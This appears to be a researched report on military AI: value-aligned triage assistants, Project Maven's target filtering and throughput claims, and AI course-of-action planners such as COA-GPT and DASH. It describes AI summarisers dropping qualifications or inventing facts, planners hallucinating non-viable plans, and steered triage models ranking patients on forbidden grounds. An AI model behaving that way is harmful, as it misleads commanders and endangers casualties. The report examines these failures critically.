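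Adams and colleagues tested the method on moral questions from the website Reddit and on ratings of chatbot answers. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it chose the option closest to the target 59% of the time on the moral questions and 68% on the chatbot answers. Instructions alone achieved 55% and 57%, and guessing would get about 50%. The task was harder than the one on which Llama 2 scored 84.3, since a target could combine up to six attributes at intermediate levels. The method also performed more evenly across high and low targets than plain instructions, under which models had trouble imitating people with low scores, apparently because their training favours answers that people consider moral or helpful. A poster from Kitware (2025) applies the regression method to triage.

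The accuracy on moral questions is low for a machine meant to stand in for a particular person. A system with that accuracy would choose the option less suited to the medic in about four cases out of ten. McVay and colleagues report better results in triage. Their steered AI matched its targets significantly more closely than the baseline AI did, both on each of the four attributes alone and on real participants' profiles combining all four. This held for language models from different developers. However, they don't report in the presentation how often the AI chose what the medic would have chosen, and it could still get many individual choices wrong despite a significant improvement over the baseline.

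### Scoring the match

To compare a medic's profile with a machine's, Cohn and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. It is zero if they are identical. If it is calculated in bits, its maximum is 1, when the two never overlap. For a medic's distribution P and a machine's distribution Q, the formula is

JSD = ½ Σ p·log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q·log₂(q/m)

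where p and q are the probabilities that the medic and the machine give to each option, m is the average of p and q, and Σ means adding up over the options.

Suppose a medic treats the soldier from his own unit first in 70% of comparable cases and the other casualty first in 30%, while an AI splits them 60% to 40%. The averages are 0.65 and 0.35. The medic's sum is 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.65) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.35), or about 0.0081, and the AI's is about 0.0078. The divergence is the mean of the two sums, about 0.008 bits, which is a very close match. For a second AI, which favours the medic's unit in only 20% of cases, the averages are 0.45 and 0.55, the sums are about 0.184 and 0.198, and the divergence is about 0.19 bits. Even an AI with the opposite leaning scores far below the maximum of 1, so a raw score means little without others to compare it with.

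An AI can score perfectly on matching a medic's leaning and still choose differently in individual cases. Suppose the medic and the AI each favour the medic's unit in seven out of ten cases. Their distributions are identical, so the divergence is zero. But the three cases in which the medic picks the other casualty may all be different from the three in which the AI does, and they would then disagree in six cases out of ten. Researchers have to compare the choices case by case to rule this out.

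### The trials

The programme's central claim is that people trust a machine more, and delegate to it more readily, if it decides as they do. The first structured test did not support this. Cohn and colleagues recruited 32 people, including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and civilian paramedics. They measured how much weight each person gave to saving the most lives and to patients' later quality of life, then showed them decisions by unnamed decision-makers and asked how far they trusted them. Scores for how closely participants and decision-makers aligned did not significantly predict trust for either attribute.

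The researchers concluded that they had asked too few questions and that participants had found the scenarios unclear. For the next study, they added a score for the severity of each patient's injuries and showed participants both the options the AI had chosen and those it had rejected. Alignment now predicted trust and delegation when the attribute was the number of lives saved, but the results for quality of life remained weak. The researchers then reanalysed the data using a new way of scoring preferences, based on how a larger group of people had answered the same questions. This time, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes.

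Each of these changes has a sensible reason. But the researchers developed the new scoring after the old scoring had failed on one attribute, then applied it to the same data. Trying several analyses raises the chance of finding a relationship by luck, so the result needed confirmation in a new group.

The evaluation by McVay and colleagues comes closest to providing it. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, including 52 combat medics, and analysed results from 64. They measured each participant's attributes, then showed them decisions by aligned, misaligned and baseline AIs and asked them to rate their trust in each. The slides are undated, but they include the work on combined attributes that Kitware assigns to the second phase, which suggests that the trial took place in 2025 or later.

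Alignment predicted trust in this trial, with statistically significant correlations of 0.22 when the AI matched people on a single attribute and 0.23 when it matched them on several. Alignment also predicted which AI people would delegate to. Each one-unit rise in the alignment measure multiplied the odds of preferring the aligned AI by 2.75, but it's unclear how much a modest improvement would matter without knowing how large a unit is. In forced choices between the aligned and baseline AIs, delegators chose the aligned one 85% of the time.

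Smith and colleagues found a similar relationship among 263 civilians with no medical training. Each participant made a choice in four triage scenarios, and then saw a decision-maker make either the same choice or the opposite one in a similar dilemma. An AI that made the same choice had 1.87 times the odds of a higher trust rating. The correlation was 0.22 among people recruited through Amazon's marketplace for online tasks and 0.15 among those recruited through Reddit. But part of the survey asked whether the decision-maker's approach matched the participant's own, so some of the link between agreement and "trust" may come from people simply noticing the agreement.

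The same study tested whether explanations help. Some participants saw the AI's reasons, some could click a button to read them and some got none. People without explanations gave lower ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. Smith and colleagues write that explanations helped most when the participant and the AI already agreed. Their estimates weakly suggest the opposite, that the lack of an explanation lowered trust more among people who disagreed with the AI. That difference wasn't significant either, so the study doesn't settle whether explanations help.

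Two further publications from 2025 address the same question. *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI* (Summerville, Marti and colleagues, 2025) is a short conference paper by members of the team that measures attributes. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), whose title gives the programme's main finding, is a journal article on the triage of critical casualties that appeared online that October.

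British medics took part that same month, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. Dstl ran the trial with equipment and methods from the DARPA programme. Participants first answered desktop scenarios and then worked through a simulated mass-casualty event in virtual reality. They reviewed the decisions of a lead "medic" whose priorities matched or clashed with their own, and decided whether they would trust that medic enough to delegate. They learned that the medic was an AI only after the exercise. Dstl's account, published in March 2026, doesn't include the number of participants or the results. The results could show whether the American finding holds up when a second country's scientists test a different group of medics.

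### How much trust does alignment buy?

A correlation of 0.22 or 0.23 is small. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in trust that is associated with alignment, about 5%. The other 95% is associated with other factors, such as how trusting the medic is in general, how clear the scenario was or whether the decision looked medically sound. If both measures roughly follow a bell curve, the better-aligned of two AIs picked at random would get the higher trust rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

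This is compatible with the figure of 85%. A trust rating depends partly on how generously a person rates, which weakens the correlation. A direct choice between two machines removes this variation, because the same person judges both. The aligned AI was also built to match that person, so the contrast between the two was large. Alignment seems to matter a good deal when a medic has to choose between two machines.

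Medics in the field could also choose to delegate to neither. McVay and colleagues do not report how many participants declined to delegate or would have liked to. If half had wanted to make every decision themselves, the aligned AI could still have been chosen in 85% of the forced choices. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* says the programme's second phase aims to raise the preference for aligned over baseline systems from 60% to 85%. Its *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* gives the same figures as the share of human decisions delegated to AI, a much stronger claim that the forced-choice result doesn't support.

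DARPA's original design included a human triage professional whose decisions participants would judge alongside the machines'. McVay and colleagues report comparisons only between AIs. Medics' preference for an aligned AI over a baseline one would be more useful to a commander if it were also clear how both compare with a human colleague.

Cohn and colleagues also hid the fact that the decision-maker was a machine, which ensures that people react to its decisions and not to their feelings about AI. But a medic on operations would know it was a machine, and that could weaken or strengthen the effect of alignment. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions and another in which people were more willing to delegate to a machine, partly because they saw it as having no interests of its own.

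### Trust and good decisions

Even a strong link between alignment and delegation would not show whether delegation helps patients. The scenarios have no agreed right answer, so a trial can record whether people liked the decisions but not how many were correct. Participants in the civilian pilot knew nothing about triage, yet they too gave higher ratings to an AI that agreed with them. Agreement therefore seems to raise trust whether or not the person has good judgement.

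Turek presents the alignment score as a way to establish "appropriate trust", meaning trust that the system deserves. But a close match is a reason to trust the system only if the medic it matches is reliable, and a close match to a poor medic is a reason not to trust it. Either medic would probably find a system that closely matched their own decisions trustworthy.

The programme's materials point to two different people the AI might copy, an expert or its user. McVay and colleagues describe setting the AI to decide as a particular expert would, and Dstl hopes that an experienced medic's principles could guide other practitioners. In the trials, however, trust was linked to the AI's similarity to the user. An inexperienced medic might therefore prefer an AI that shares his own priorities to one that shares an expert's. Developers who want to spread expertise may have to accept less trust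 from the people who most need that expertise.

A close copy is also a poor source of second opinions, because it may share the medic's errors. If both underestimate how badly quiet patients are hurt, the medic won't notice the mistake in the copy's choices. A machine with different priorities would at least make choices that the medic would question. The lack of a second opinion matters less if the machine works on other patients while the medic is busy, which is the use that the casualty forecasts suggest.

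The best argument for alignment is that somebody's values will decide these cases anyway. When the medical facts don't favour either of two casualties, a general-purpose language model still picks one, and its training has given it leanings that no medic chose. Hu and colleagues found that one unsteered model picked the option labelled "high" in about 61% of cases. Stating a target at least makes the preference visible and allows somebody to be held responsible for it. This is a reason to set the model's values openly, but it doesn't necessarily favour using one medic's values, since an army could set them by policy for everyone.

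### Personal preferences and impartial care

Medics may have no right to act on some of the preferences that the programme measures. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects wounded and sick soldiers on all sides, states: "Only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment." It also forbids adverse distinctions based on nationality or similar criteria. Additional Protocol I of 1977 allows only medical grounds for distinguishing among the wounded. Britain is a party to the protocol and the United States is not, but the Convention binds both.

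A medic would break this rule by treating a comrade before an enemy soldier with worse wounds, or by treating an attacker last on the grounds that he deserves it. Choosing whether to stay with one patient or search for others raises no such problem, because the medic can decide on medical grounds. Personal safety is a separate issue because it concerns the risk to the medic, not the ranking of patients.

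The scenarios on affiliation mostly avoid an open breach of Article 12 by making the injuries comparable. If two patients are equally urgent, medical reasons can't rank them, and the article doesn't specify how the medic should choose. Read strictly, though, it still rules out favouring one's own unit. The medic could instead treat the nearer patient first or toss a coin.

The danger grows when a preference measured in close cases is applied to every case. The formula of Adams and colleagues picks the option closest to the target on the attributes its developers listed. If medical urgency isn't one of them, even a large difference in injuries has no effect on the choice. In the *ALIGN* demonstration, the model instructed to value moral desert passed over the more seriously injured thief. The patients were not soldiers, but treating prisoners of war this way would be unlawful.

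Software could also spread a bias further than a person can. A medic who favours his own unit affects only the patients he reaches, but a copy of his judgement might run in every aid station in a brigade. Its developers would have to decide whether the copy should still favour that medic's unit.

Cohn and colleagues warn that personalisation could amplify individual biases. For example, a system modelled on a medic who focuses strongly on quality of life might give patients with severe disabilities lower priority. They argue that such systems should add to medical doctrine without overriding it. The language model in their study looked up official triage guidance before answering, which is a step towards this, but the trials measured trust and didn't test whether the model followed the guidance when it conflicted with a medic's preference. Kitware has added a component that predicts how relevant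 each attribute is to a given scenario. If its predictions are right, this could stop affiliation from influencing decisions where it shouldn't.

A firmer safeguard would be to rank patients by medical urgency first and let personal preferences decide only between equals. Someone would still have to define "equal", and a definition narrow enough to prevent favouritism would leave the preferences almost nothing to decide. Developers could also leave affiliation and merit out of the copy, or set both to zero for every medic, but the machine would then be a less faithful copy of anyone who favours comrades. Alignment accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust, so trust would probably fall only slightly, though no trial has yet offered medics a machine that matches them in everything except the preferences the law forbids.

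## Does AI reduce the information burden on commanders and analysts?

Medics in the DARPA trials began with a short list of casualties and options. Intelligence analysts have to draw up their own list from far more material than they can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, said one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage.

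### From drone video to a shared map

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to deal with that footage. In the founding memo, the Department of Defense told the team to begin by automating part of the analysis of drone video in the campaign against Islamic State, to "reduce the human factors burden". According to a Department of Defense news story from that year, the software would first look for 38 classes of object. In Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017), Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the project, said that adding 1,000 analysts was neither realistic nor feasible. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over.

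Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which is what most reports now mean by "Maven". The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book on the project is a source for CSIS. The data sources feed a single map. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes yellow boxes that mark possible targets and blue outlines that mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. A user can select a target, compare the available aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack without leaving the program.

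Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says this work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was Maven's founding director, told an interviewer in 2026 that analysts once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Cukor was speaking from memory and has a stake in the project, but his account explains why a shared map appeals to analysts even without AI.

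Language models came later. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, made by the US company Anthropic, to classified networks. Users can now ask the software questions in ordinary language, have it work through documents they upload, and have it look for patterns across thousands of detections. Officials say Maven processes about six million pages of text a day (UA.News, *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*). During the 38-day air war against Iran in 2026, Pentagon users used 20 billion tokens, or fragments of text, a day (Breaking Defense, *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*). Neither figure measures how much reading the software saved, because nobody would have read six million pages a day without it.

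The Pentagon may have to replace Claude in Maven. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months. CSIS reports that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply classified networks, but it was unclear which of their models would run in Maven.

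The dispute hasn't slowed Maven's spread. It had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). A March memo ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, with its own long-term budget line, by the end of September. The Marine Corps opened accounts to every level of command on 1 October, and Stanley has described new uses in logistics, readiness and budgeting. The office in charge is now called the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order to replace the term "AI". In November its spokespeople would not confirm who directs the Maven Smart System, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

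### What each step can drop or invent

A system like Maven uses several steps to cut down what people must read, and each step can omit real information or add false information.

Maven starts by detecting objects. A computer-vision model scores each part of an image on how likely it is to show, say, a truck, and draws a box if the score passes a threshold. If some footage contains 100 trucks, the model might find 90 of them and draw 200 false boxes at a low threshold, or find 60 and draw 20 false boxes at a high one. Whoever sets the threshold has to choose between missing trucks and wasting analysts' attention, and an analyst who sees only the boxes may not know which choice they made. In earlier tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and it did worse outside the desert landscapes that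 dominated its training data. CSIS writes that the platform has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no newer accuracy figures.

The software then merges reports of the same object. In an example from the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, an Iranian mentions on Telegram that a missile launcher has passed their house, and Maven matches the post with satellite data on emissions from military radios, so the analyst reads one entry instead of two. But if the software merges reports of two different launchers, one is missing from the map, and if it fails to merge two reports of the same launcher, the map shows the same launcher twice.

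Merging reports can also create false confidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a launcher is in a village, and a reported sighting is four times as likely if the launcher is there as if it isn't. One report raises the chance to about 31%, and three independent reports raise it to about 88%. If all three reports repeat the same rumour, the chance should stay at about 31%, but software that treats them as independent will calculate 88%.

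Ranking puts the most urgent items at the top, and people work down the list until they run out of time. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a training exercise in which an AI system monitored a hotel's cameras. A role-player in a simple disguise left through a side exit with his head lowered. The software didn't recognise him and ranked that camera below others with more confident matches. Nobody looked at the footage until another sensor suggested that he had left. An analyst then rewound it and recognised him by his uneven walk.

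A language model that summarises text can drop a qualification, so that "an untested source claims the bridge may be mined" becomes "the bridge is mined". It can also state something that appears in none of the reports. Software that uses a model to answer questions about reports usually searches for relevant passages, then has the model write an answer from them. If the only report of a minefield uses the village's old name, the search may miss it. The model will then answer that no report mentions a minefield, which a tired officer could easily take to mean that there isn't one.

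Omissions from an AI summary are harder to catch than unsupported claims. Suppose experts agree that 200 reports contain ten facts that matter, and a summary gives nine of them plus one unsupported claim. An analyst can catch that claim by looking for its source, but finding the missing fact would mean reading all 200 reports, which is the work the summary was meant to save. A useful test of these tools would therefore count omissions and errors separately, against a list of important facts that people had drawn up beforehand. CSIS's account of Maven's text tools, based largely on Palantir's documents and demonstrations, doesn't give a rate for either.

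Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers. They argue that analysts who don't use AI risk breaching their own professional standard of comprehensive coverage. But they also found that AI adds uncertainty to an assessment, since its outputs are probabilities and analysts often can't tell how it reached them. The senior officials in their study trusted AI's findings more when a source that didn't use AI backed them up. They also had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than in its ability to work out causes. This seems sensible, because a person can check whether AI has correctly identified a truck by looking at the image, but can't check its explanation of why the truck is there in the same way.

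### Where the output figures come from

The most quoted figure about Maven, that about 20 people did the work of 2,000, comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* by Probasco (2024), a researcher at CSET. She writes that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises with a cell of roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff.

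Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, most of whom had worked on Maven or used it, and watched one development exercise. Her brief doesn't specify which measure of performance the corps matched, and it compares a real war with exercises that used practice targets. It also leaves unclear whether the 2,000 people did only the jobs that the 20 did, or how much analysts and engineers outside the cell contributed. CSIS quotes the passage as the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity, and a 2026 CSET brief repeats the comparison, but neither citation is independent evidence for it.

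Probasco wrote that Army leaders wanted units to be able to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency then ran much of Maven, called this a "new vision" that the Army was trying to meet, according to Breaking Defense. By March 2026, Whitworth was saying that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites The Register. A goal for decisions by soldiers had become a claim about suggestions from software, which are much easier to produce quickly.

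The claim about language models comes from Manson. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports her as saying Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS traces a fivefold gain in targeting speed to an anonymous official in her book, from the agency Whitworth led. These are probably the same claim, which would then rest on one unnamed person at an organisation that helped to build the system. The published accounts don't explain how anyone measured the gain.

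The claims are also hard to reconcile. A rate of 5,000 a day is about 208 an hour, roughly a fifth of 1,000 an hour, although the higher figure could describe a short peak. Stanley said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in the air war against Iran, which is about 342 a day. That figure neither confirms nor refutes either claim, because the supply of aircraft and bombs also limits strikes, and some processed targets may have been rejected. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that, during the war, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed.

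CSIS cites one outside audit, which covers the wider effort to link the US military's sensors, commanders and weapons. Maven is now a central part of that effort. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon had not yet specified concrete goals for the effort or tracked progress towards them. Until it does, nobody can tell from a rise in the number of targets processed whether commanders are making better decisions.

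### Less work for the analyst, more for the approver

Suppose the 18th Airborne Corps had a cell of 20 reviewers and Maven sent them 1,000 recommendations an hour. Each reviewer would get 50 an hour, or 72 seconds for each. If five of the 50 were difficult and took five minutes each, the other 45 would get about 47 seconds each. To spend five minutes on every recommendation, the corps would need 84 reviewers, which is still far fewer than 2,000 but more than four times the size of the cell.

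Cukor's estimate shows that people can end up thinking less about each target even when the software works as promised. An analyst who handled one target an hour and spent 3% of that time on analysis thought about the target for 108 seconds. The reviewer in this example has no data to gather and spends the whole hour on analysis, but has only 72 seconds for each target.

The officer who approves strikes is worse off. If the software makes 1,000 recommendations an hour and reviewers reject 90% of them, 100 still reach that officer, who has 36 seconds for each. When a cell needed hours to prepare a target, the delay limited how many decisions anyone had to make. Software removes that limit along with the delay, unless the commander sets a new one.

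CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgement. That could be true if a unit handles the same number of targets as before and spends the time it saves on checking them, but not if it uses that time to handle more targets. Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first, came round to the software, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea of why it had flagged each target. This single account doesn't establish how many of those targets were wrong.

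Palantir's software can reduce the human role further. *Special Report*, Rozouvan's article for the defence publisher Janes, draws on conversations with company representatives in May 2026. It reports that parts of the process can be automated so that a person approves the target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targets and passed them on by phone or tablet. This leaves the soldier with almost no work, but also with responsibility for catching every mistake that the earlier steps let through.

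### Measured effects on workload

A controlled study in a related field suggests that automation can improve results without making the work feel easier. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators on a flight simulation. The aviators had to simultaneously track a target, manage resources, monitor the aircraft's systems and handle radio messages. They could switch on automation for any of these tasks, and the software prompted them to do so when their performance dropped. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, two with 70% reliable automation and two with 90% reliable automation.

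Aviators scored 1.06 points higher on the task with each 10% increase in their use of the automation. But their ratings of their own workload hardly changed, and the small difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.957). The effort may have moved from doing the tasks to supervising them, because the aviators had to decide when to hand over a task and then watch for mistakes, but the study didn't test this explanation.

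The study is also limited as evidence about Maven. Its 17 participants were too few to rule out a modest reduction in workload. The aviators chose how much automation to use, so some of the link between automation and higher scores could reflect who used it and when. Flying a simulator is also unlike reading intelligence reports, where an analyst may have hours to work and may never find out whether an answer was right.

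Aviators were also more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was higher, and they used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable. If officers who approve targets behave the same way, they will accept more of the machine's suggestions when they have the least time to check them.

Scientists at Dstl tried to measure AI's effect on intelligence analysts using speed, accuracy, heart rate and questionnaires about how demanding the work felt. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023) reports that such experiments were less helpful than the scientists had hoped. Few military analysts are free to take part, so the samples can be too small for statistical significance, and nobody can usually say what would have happened if the analysts had decided differently. Some analysts told the scientists that working with an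 AI felt like babysitting "a narrow-minded genius", which suggests that it gave them extra work as well as help.

### The triage trap

Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, thinks the "triage trap" is a bigger concern than workload. In this trap, software determines which options reach a commander before the commander starts to weigh them. A commander with automation bias can still see alternatives to the software's recommendation, but one in the triage trap sees only one target, because the software has filtered out the others, and can only approve or refuse it. Telling that commander to be more sceptical won't help much, since there is nothing on the screen to compare the target with.

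An enemy can exploit the filter by learning what it ranks highly. Talbert cites open-source reports of Chinese exercises in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from real forces, and one side lost about half its strength. He admits that the details are limited and that his hotel example is only an illustration. He explains how such failures could happen but does not estimate how often they do.

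Commanders have never seen all the options. Staff officers have always decided what to leave out of a briefing, and before Maven much of the drone footage never reached anyone. This is a good argument against going back to the old system, but it doesn't remove the problem of AI filtering what commanders see. A commander can ask a staff officer what he left out and why. A single model used in every headquarters would also tend to miss the same things everywhere, just as a copied medic's bias could spread to every aid station.

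Talbert's main remedy is for doctrine to state when software must show competing explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer. He adds several safeguards for the people who use it:

- Where numbers allow, the person who finds a target should not be the one who authorises the attack.
- The software should hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement.
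- Questioning a target should take no more clicks than approving it.
- Before a strike, the decision-maker should state in one sentence why this target meets the criteria now.

He accepts that these measures take time and staff, that people under pressure will find ways round them, and that some make no sense in missile defence, where a crew may have only seconds. They also conflict with the output that Maven's supporters advertise. If writing the sentence takes 20 seconds, that is more than a quarter of the 72 seconds in the earlier example. If the software shows two alternatives alongside each of the 1,000 recommendations, reviewers have 3,000 items to check at 24 seconds each. An army that adopts the safeguards will have to settle for fewer targets an hour or hire more reviewers.

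Most of the safeguards also apply only to what is already on the screen, and Talbert concedes that they can't fully prevent the trap. A unit could check the filter by having analysts review a random sample of what the software discarded. If it discards 100,000 items a day and analysts find nothing important in a sample of 300, they can be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of the discarded items mattered. That could still be 1,000 items. This check would reveal a filter that was failing badly, but it would probably miss a single important item, such as footage from the one camera that showed a man leaving by the side door.

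## Can AI draft and compare military plans?

Once analysts have located the enemy, a military staff plans its response in steps, from reading the order from higher command to writing a new one for the units below. Developers have built or proposed software for every step, but officers can catch its mistakes more easily at some steps than at others.

An officer can check a machine's reading of an order against the order itself. In an experiment described in Small Wars Journal, 14 students analysed a mission using the Army's standard methods, while two others built AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) to do the same. The experiment can't separate the effect of AI from that of team size, since 14 people also spend time coordinating with each other.

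Proposed courses of action are harder to check because there is no original to compare them with. Software can test each plan against a simulated enemy, but the result depends on how the developers made that enemy behave. Comparing the plans also requires deciding how much each criterion matters. Suppose a staff scores two plans out of 10. The first gets 9 for speed and 4 for keeping casualties low, and the second gets 5 and 7. If both criteria count equally, the first plan wins by 6.5 to 6. If casualties count for 60% and speed for 40%, the second wins by 6.2 to 6. Software can calculate these scores, but the commander still has to decide how many casualties a faster attack is worth.

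Writing the final order mostly requires attention to detail and consistency. A program can check that every unit has a task and that no two columns need the same road at the same time, but it can't determine from the order alone whether the plan is good.

### COA-GPT

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a program from the US Army's research laboratory that proposes, revises and simulates courses of action. The program sends a written prompt to a language model, which in the original tests was OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The prompt tells the model to act as a commander's assistant and includes a few lines of doctrine, such as the names of six forms of manoeuvre. It also gives the mission, which is to cross a river from west to east, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective on the far side. The model also receives the names and coordinates of four bridges, and the type and exact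 position of every friendly and enemy unit. One version adds a satellite image with the forces marked on it.

The model returns its plan in JSON, a structured text format that other programs can read. Each plan has a name, an overview of the strategy and one command for every friendly unit. The only two commands available are to move to a point and fight whatever the unit meets on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit.

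An officer sees the plan as arrows on a map with a short description, types a correction and gets a revised plan. In their experiment, Goecks and Waytowich used the same two corrections every time. The first told both friendly aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation unit. The second sent only the scout unit to one of the bridges and split the remaining ground forces into two groups to advance on the enemy's artillery.

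To score the plans, the researchers ran them in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, with 16 friendly units against 17 enemy ones. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and for each one that retreated across a bridge. The researchers generated five plans with each version of the program and ran each plan ten times.

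Even without corrections, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier programs that had learned the scenario by trial and error. The best of those had trained on 112,000 simulated battles, whereas COA-GPT produced a plan in seconds. Corrections made the scores higher and more consistent. The best version scored 3.4% below a human expert, but COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the expert or the earlier programs did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest it lost more because it gave each unit a single command at the start, while the others could give new orders throughout the battle.

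That difference put COA-GPT at a disadvantage, but other features of the test helped it. The corrections came from people who knew the scenario, so the improvement mostly shows that the model could follow good advice. The 50 runs for each version came from five plans, each run ten times, and the repeats add little new information because the game is mostly deterministic.

The simulator also left out much of what makes a river crossing difficult. The enemy's ground units held fixed positions near the crossings, and its aircraft flew a set patrol. The model had the location of every enemy unit, which no real commander would have. The listed scoring rules give no points for taking the objective, and they ignore time, fuel and civilians. They also count one friendly loss as equal to one enemy loss, so two results that few commanders would consider equal can get the same score. If all 16 friendly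 units cross once, a plan that destroys all 17 enemy units and loses eight of its own scores 250, and so does a plan that destroys nine and loses none.

GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, so these scores are out of date. COA-GPT is still in development. In July 2026 it was part of a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California, where leaders could direct the software by drawing on a shared map, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). The Army calls it an experimental testbed, and the article includes no new performance figures.

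### The Air Force's DASH experiments

Since 2025 the US Air Force has run experiments comparing AI tools with battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The experiments are called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The first took place in April 2025, according to AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming*. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports the Air Force's claim that AI made planning seven times faster in that experiment without causing more mistakes.

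The second round, held that summer, involved choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. Six companies and an Air Force team watched battle managers work, then had two weeks to build tools for them. Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the project, said the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. He added the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that paired a target with an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

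The official account was more positive. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as people and generated 30 times as many options. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that above 90%. Claude's figures give only about three times as many options, so the two officials were probably describing different measurements.

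The speed figures also vary with what people count. Cutting the time from 16 minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold improvement, but Breaking Defense calculates the time per option and gets a 400-fold improvement. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster (quoted in Collins, 2026, *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*).

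The eight seconds don't include the time a person needs to find the plans that won't work. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If a battle manager spent ten seconds on each, checking the options for a single problem would take about 50 minutes. The software could rank the options and show people only the top few, but their choice would then depend on how good the ranking was.

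In the third round, held in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel had an hour to solve problems that also involved space, cyber and electronic warfare. Some were unusual, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of these were viable and tactically valid. AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid.

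This is the strongest published result for machine planning, but it compares the best tool with people in general. The Air Force didn't publish the other tools' scores. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026) that the organisers had deliberately put the human planners under stress and given them unfamiliar problems. Most had trained for air operations, and one had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and the people often forgot or misremembered details. The company with the winning tool had reformatted all the data and adjusted the spreadsheets beforehand. The tool's time of less than a minute excludes that work, which somebody would have to do quickly in a real crisis.

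The third round also doesn't show that developers have fixed the problem with cloud. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so organisers announced effects such as airfield closures themselves. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. But a plan containing only true information can still fail if it omits a relevant fact, as in the infrared example.

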